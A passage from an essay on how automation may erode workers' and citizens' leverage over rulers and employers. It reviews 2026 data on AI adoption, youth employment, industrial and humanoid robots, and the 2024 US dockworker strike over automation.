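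Allies can add to a ruler's spare capacity. If Saudi troops could have replaced another 0.2 of Bahrain's force, the king's spare capacity would have risen from 0.3 to 0.5, and he could have survived a refusal by half his own men. Foreign pressure can also help citizens, as it helped Bahrain's dismissed workers.

The formula also gives everyone's refusal equal weight, so it represents sabotage worst. A few engineers who know how to shut down a power grid could do more damage than thousands of clerks who stay at home. Automation may increase the engineers' leverage for a time, because one hidden fault can disable all the machines that a ruler has used to replace his soldiers. But the ruler also has only a few engineers to watch.

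Legitimacy may matter more than any of the numbers, as German officials' different responses to Kapp and Hitler suggest. An elected leader who automates the police under an ordinary budget law might never face a refusal rate near 0.5.

### Paid work in late 2026

In the example, production has lost a fifth of its human work after a year. The United States in late 2026 looks closer to year 0. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026.

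The figures have been harder to interpret since then. After President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", the bureau put the new term in its questionnaire. The share of firms that didn't know whether they used AI rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

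Large firms are more likely to use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison calculated from the same survey that about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50. But the survey counts a firm as a user whether it handles all its customers' complaints with AI or wrote one advertisement with it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the survey, finds that 57 percent of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions.

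Few firms say AI has affected how many people they employ. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the Census Bureau asked firms last winter whether AI had changed their total employment in the previous six months. Of these firms, 95.7 percent reported no change, 2.3 percent an increase and 2 percent a decrease. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut jobs by 0.7 percent over the next three.

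These surveys count jobs, which can be a poor guide to leverage because a firm might keep its whole staff even after software could do most of their work. But if that were already common, it would be odd for so many executives to report no effect on productivity either.

### Young workers

The clearest sign of change is among people starting their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analyses American payroll records up to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in less exposed ones. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the most exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier.

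Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employers seemed to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks. Drago and Laine expected pyramid replacement to begin this way.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll sample. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and adjust for rising interest rates and remote work.

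By contrast, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, even counting those who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one. It used the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. Both results could be right, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a warehouse is missing from an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. She may even have more leverage in the warehouse than she would have had as a programmer.

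Evidence from other countries is just as mixed. *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (Bertheau, 2026) reports that in France, permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) describes two European studies that disagree. Germany's ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had dropped by 14 percent since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Eurofound, a European Union agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across the EU. Eurofound classified occupations by how much people in them use AI, whereas ifo classified them by what AI could do.

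In Canada, by contrast, youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in those where AI could most easily replace young workers. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that between 2022 and 2026 the hiring rate for young people fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in the first group and from 3.2 to 3 percent in the second. Something other than AI must have caused much of the decline.

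AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some office occupations, but the size of the reduction is unsettled. Even if AI caused the whole American gap, the workers affected would be a small part of the workforce, and the senior colleagues who could bring their firms to a halt would still have their jobs.

### Factory robots and humanoids

Machines that do physical work are spreading steadily but not explosively. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number of industrial robots in use at a record 5 million in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. According to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026), China installed 354,000 of the roughly 600,000 new robots, and the federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. That would be growth of about 7 or 8 percent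 a year. Most industrial robots repeat a limited set of movements in a place arranged for them, so a factory full of them still needs people to repair them and do what they can't.

Humanoid robots could in principle work in places designed for people, but very few exist. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* reports that the federation counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, many of them bought to collect training data. Carmakers testing them typically use fewer than ten. Bank of America nevertheless expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030.

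### What 45,000 dockworkers could stop

In October 2024, 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts of the United States went on strike for three days. They were fewer than one in 3,000 American workers. The strike drove up shipping prices and left cargo backlogs at 36 ports, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. The dockworkers went back to work after employers agreed to raise pay by 62 percent over six years, from a top hourly rate of $39 to $63, but they threatened to strike again on 15 January unless the two sides also settled a dispute over automation (Fortune, 2025).

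The union and the employers reached an agreement a week before the deadline. According to Labor Notes, a publication for union activists, employers may not install equipment "devoid of human interaction". Employers need the union's consent for any new technology, and an arbitrator decides if the two sides can't agree. They can still bring in cranes that do some of the work by themselves, but the contract guarantees jobs alongside them, according to Railway Age's *Strike Averted, Again*. Nearly 99 percent of the union members who voted accepted the deal.

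Like the citizens in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the dockworkers used the leverage they had to protect themselves against losing it later. The contract that protects them runs out in 2030 and covers only some ports. At the Long Beach Container Terminal in California, machines already move containers without drivers or crane operators, so these jobs can be automated. But somebody has to buy and install the equipment at each terminal, and the workers know well in advance that it's coming.

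Office work is easier to automate because most of it already consists of text and numbers on a computer. A company can give the same program to a thousand offices in a day without buying heavy machinery. Office staff are also less likely to have a union contract that limits new technology, and American employers can usually stop recruiting when they choose. AI use is highest in information, professional services and finance. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in those sectors use it.

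AI therefore mostly starts with work whose stoppage is slower to do harm. If a consultancy's analysts strike, their clients wait for reports, whereas a dock strike leaves factories short of parts and food spoiling in containers. The staff who process bank payments or schedule trains are exceptions, and their leverage could disappear early. But a country might automate much of its office work and still be unable to withstand a strike at its ports and power stations.

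Even the dockworkers' leverage took time to work. Economists quoted in ABC News' *Longshoremen reach tentative agreement with ports, shippers, averting a potential strike* thought a second strike would have begun to damage the economy only if it lasted much more than a week. Their leverage also depended on the government's restraint. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets a president ask a court to suspend a strike that threatens national health or safety. ZNetwork reports that President Joe Biden had promised not to use it, despite protests from business groups.

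The loss of office jobs could weaken the dockworkers too. People who can't find office work may be willing to train as crane operators, and employers who can replace strikers have more spare capacity. If these recruits raised production's spare capacity in the example from 0.2 to 0.3, the strike veto would end after two years of automation instead of three.

### Which order is under way

Force still depends on people. Pilots fly most of Ukraine's drones, and no one has shown that a police robot can arrest someone who resists. Administration is more automated in some places, where software already issues fines and tax assessments, but the American tax agency lost many of its staff before it had AI that could replace them.

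No country has clearly lost any of the three vetoes to automation, so both orders are still possible. The likelier one is closer to coercion first, although news about jobs might lead readers to expect the opposite. Employers are automating office work, but strikes get their power mainly from physical work. Watching people and killing them take far less dexterity than unloading a ship, and armies at war have urgent reasons to automate both. Ukraine's ground robots ran more than four times as many missions in October 2026 as in January, while the world's stock of industrial robots was growing by 9 percent a year. These figures measure very different things, and most of the missions were supply runs, so they are better evidence of urgency than of how close either function is to running without people.

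The estimate is weaker for countries at peace, which may buy few armed machines for years. China is especially hard to place, because it leads in factory robots and its police already rely heavily on AI. If humanoid robots improve as quickly as their makers hope, they could automate the last parts of both functions at about the same time.
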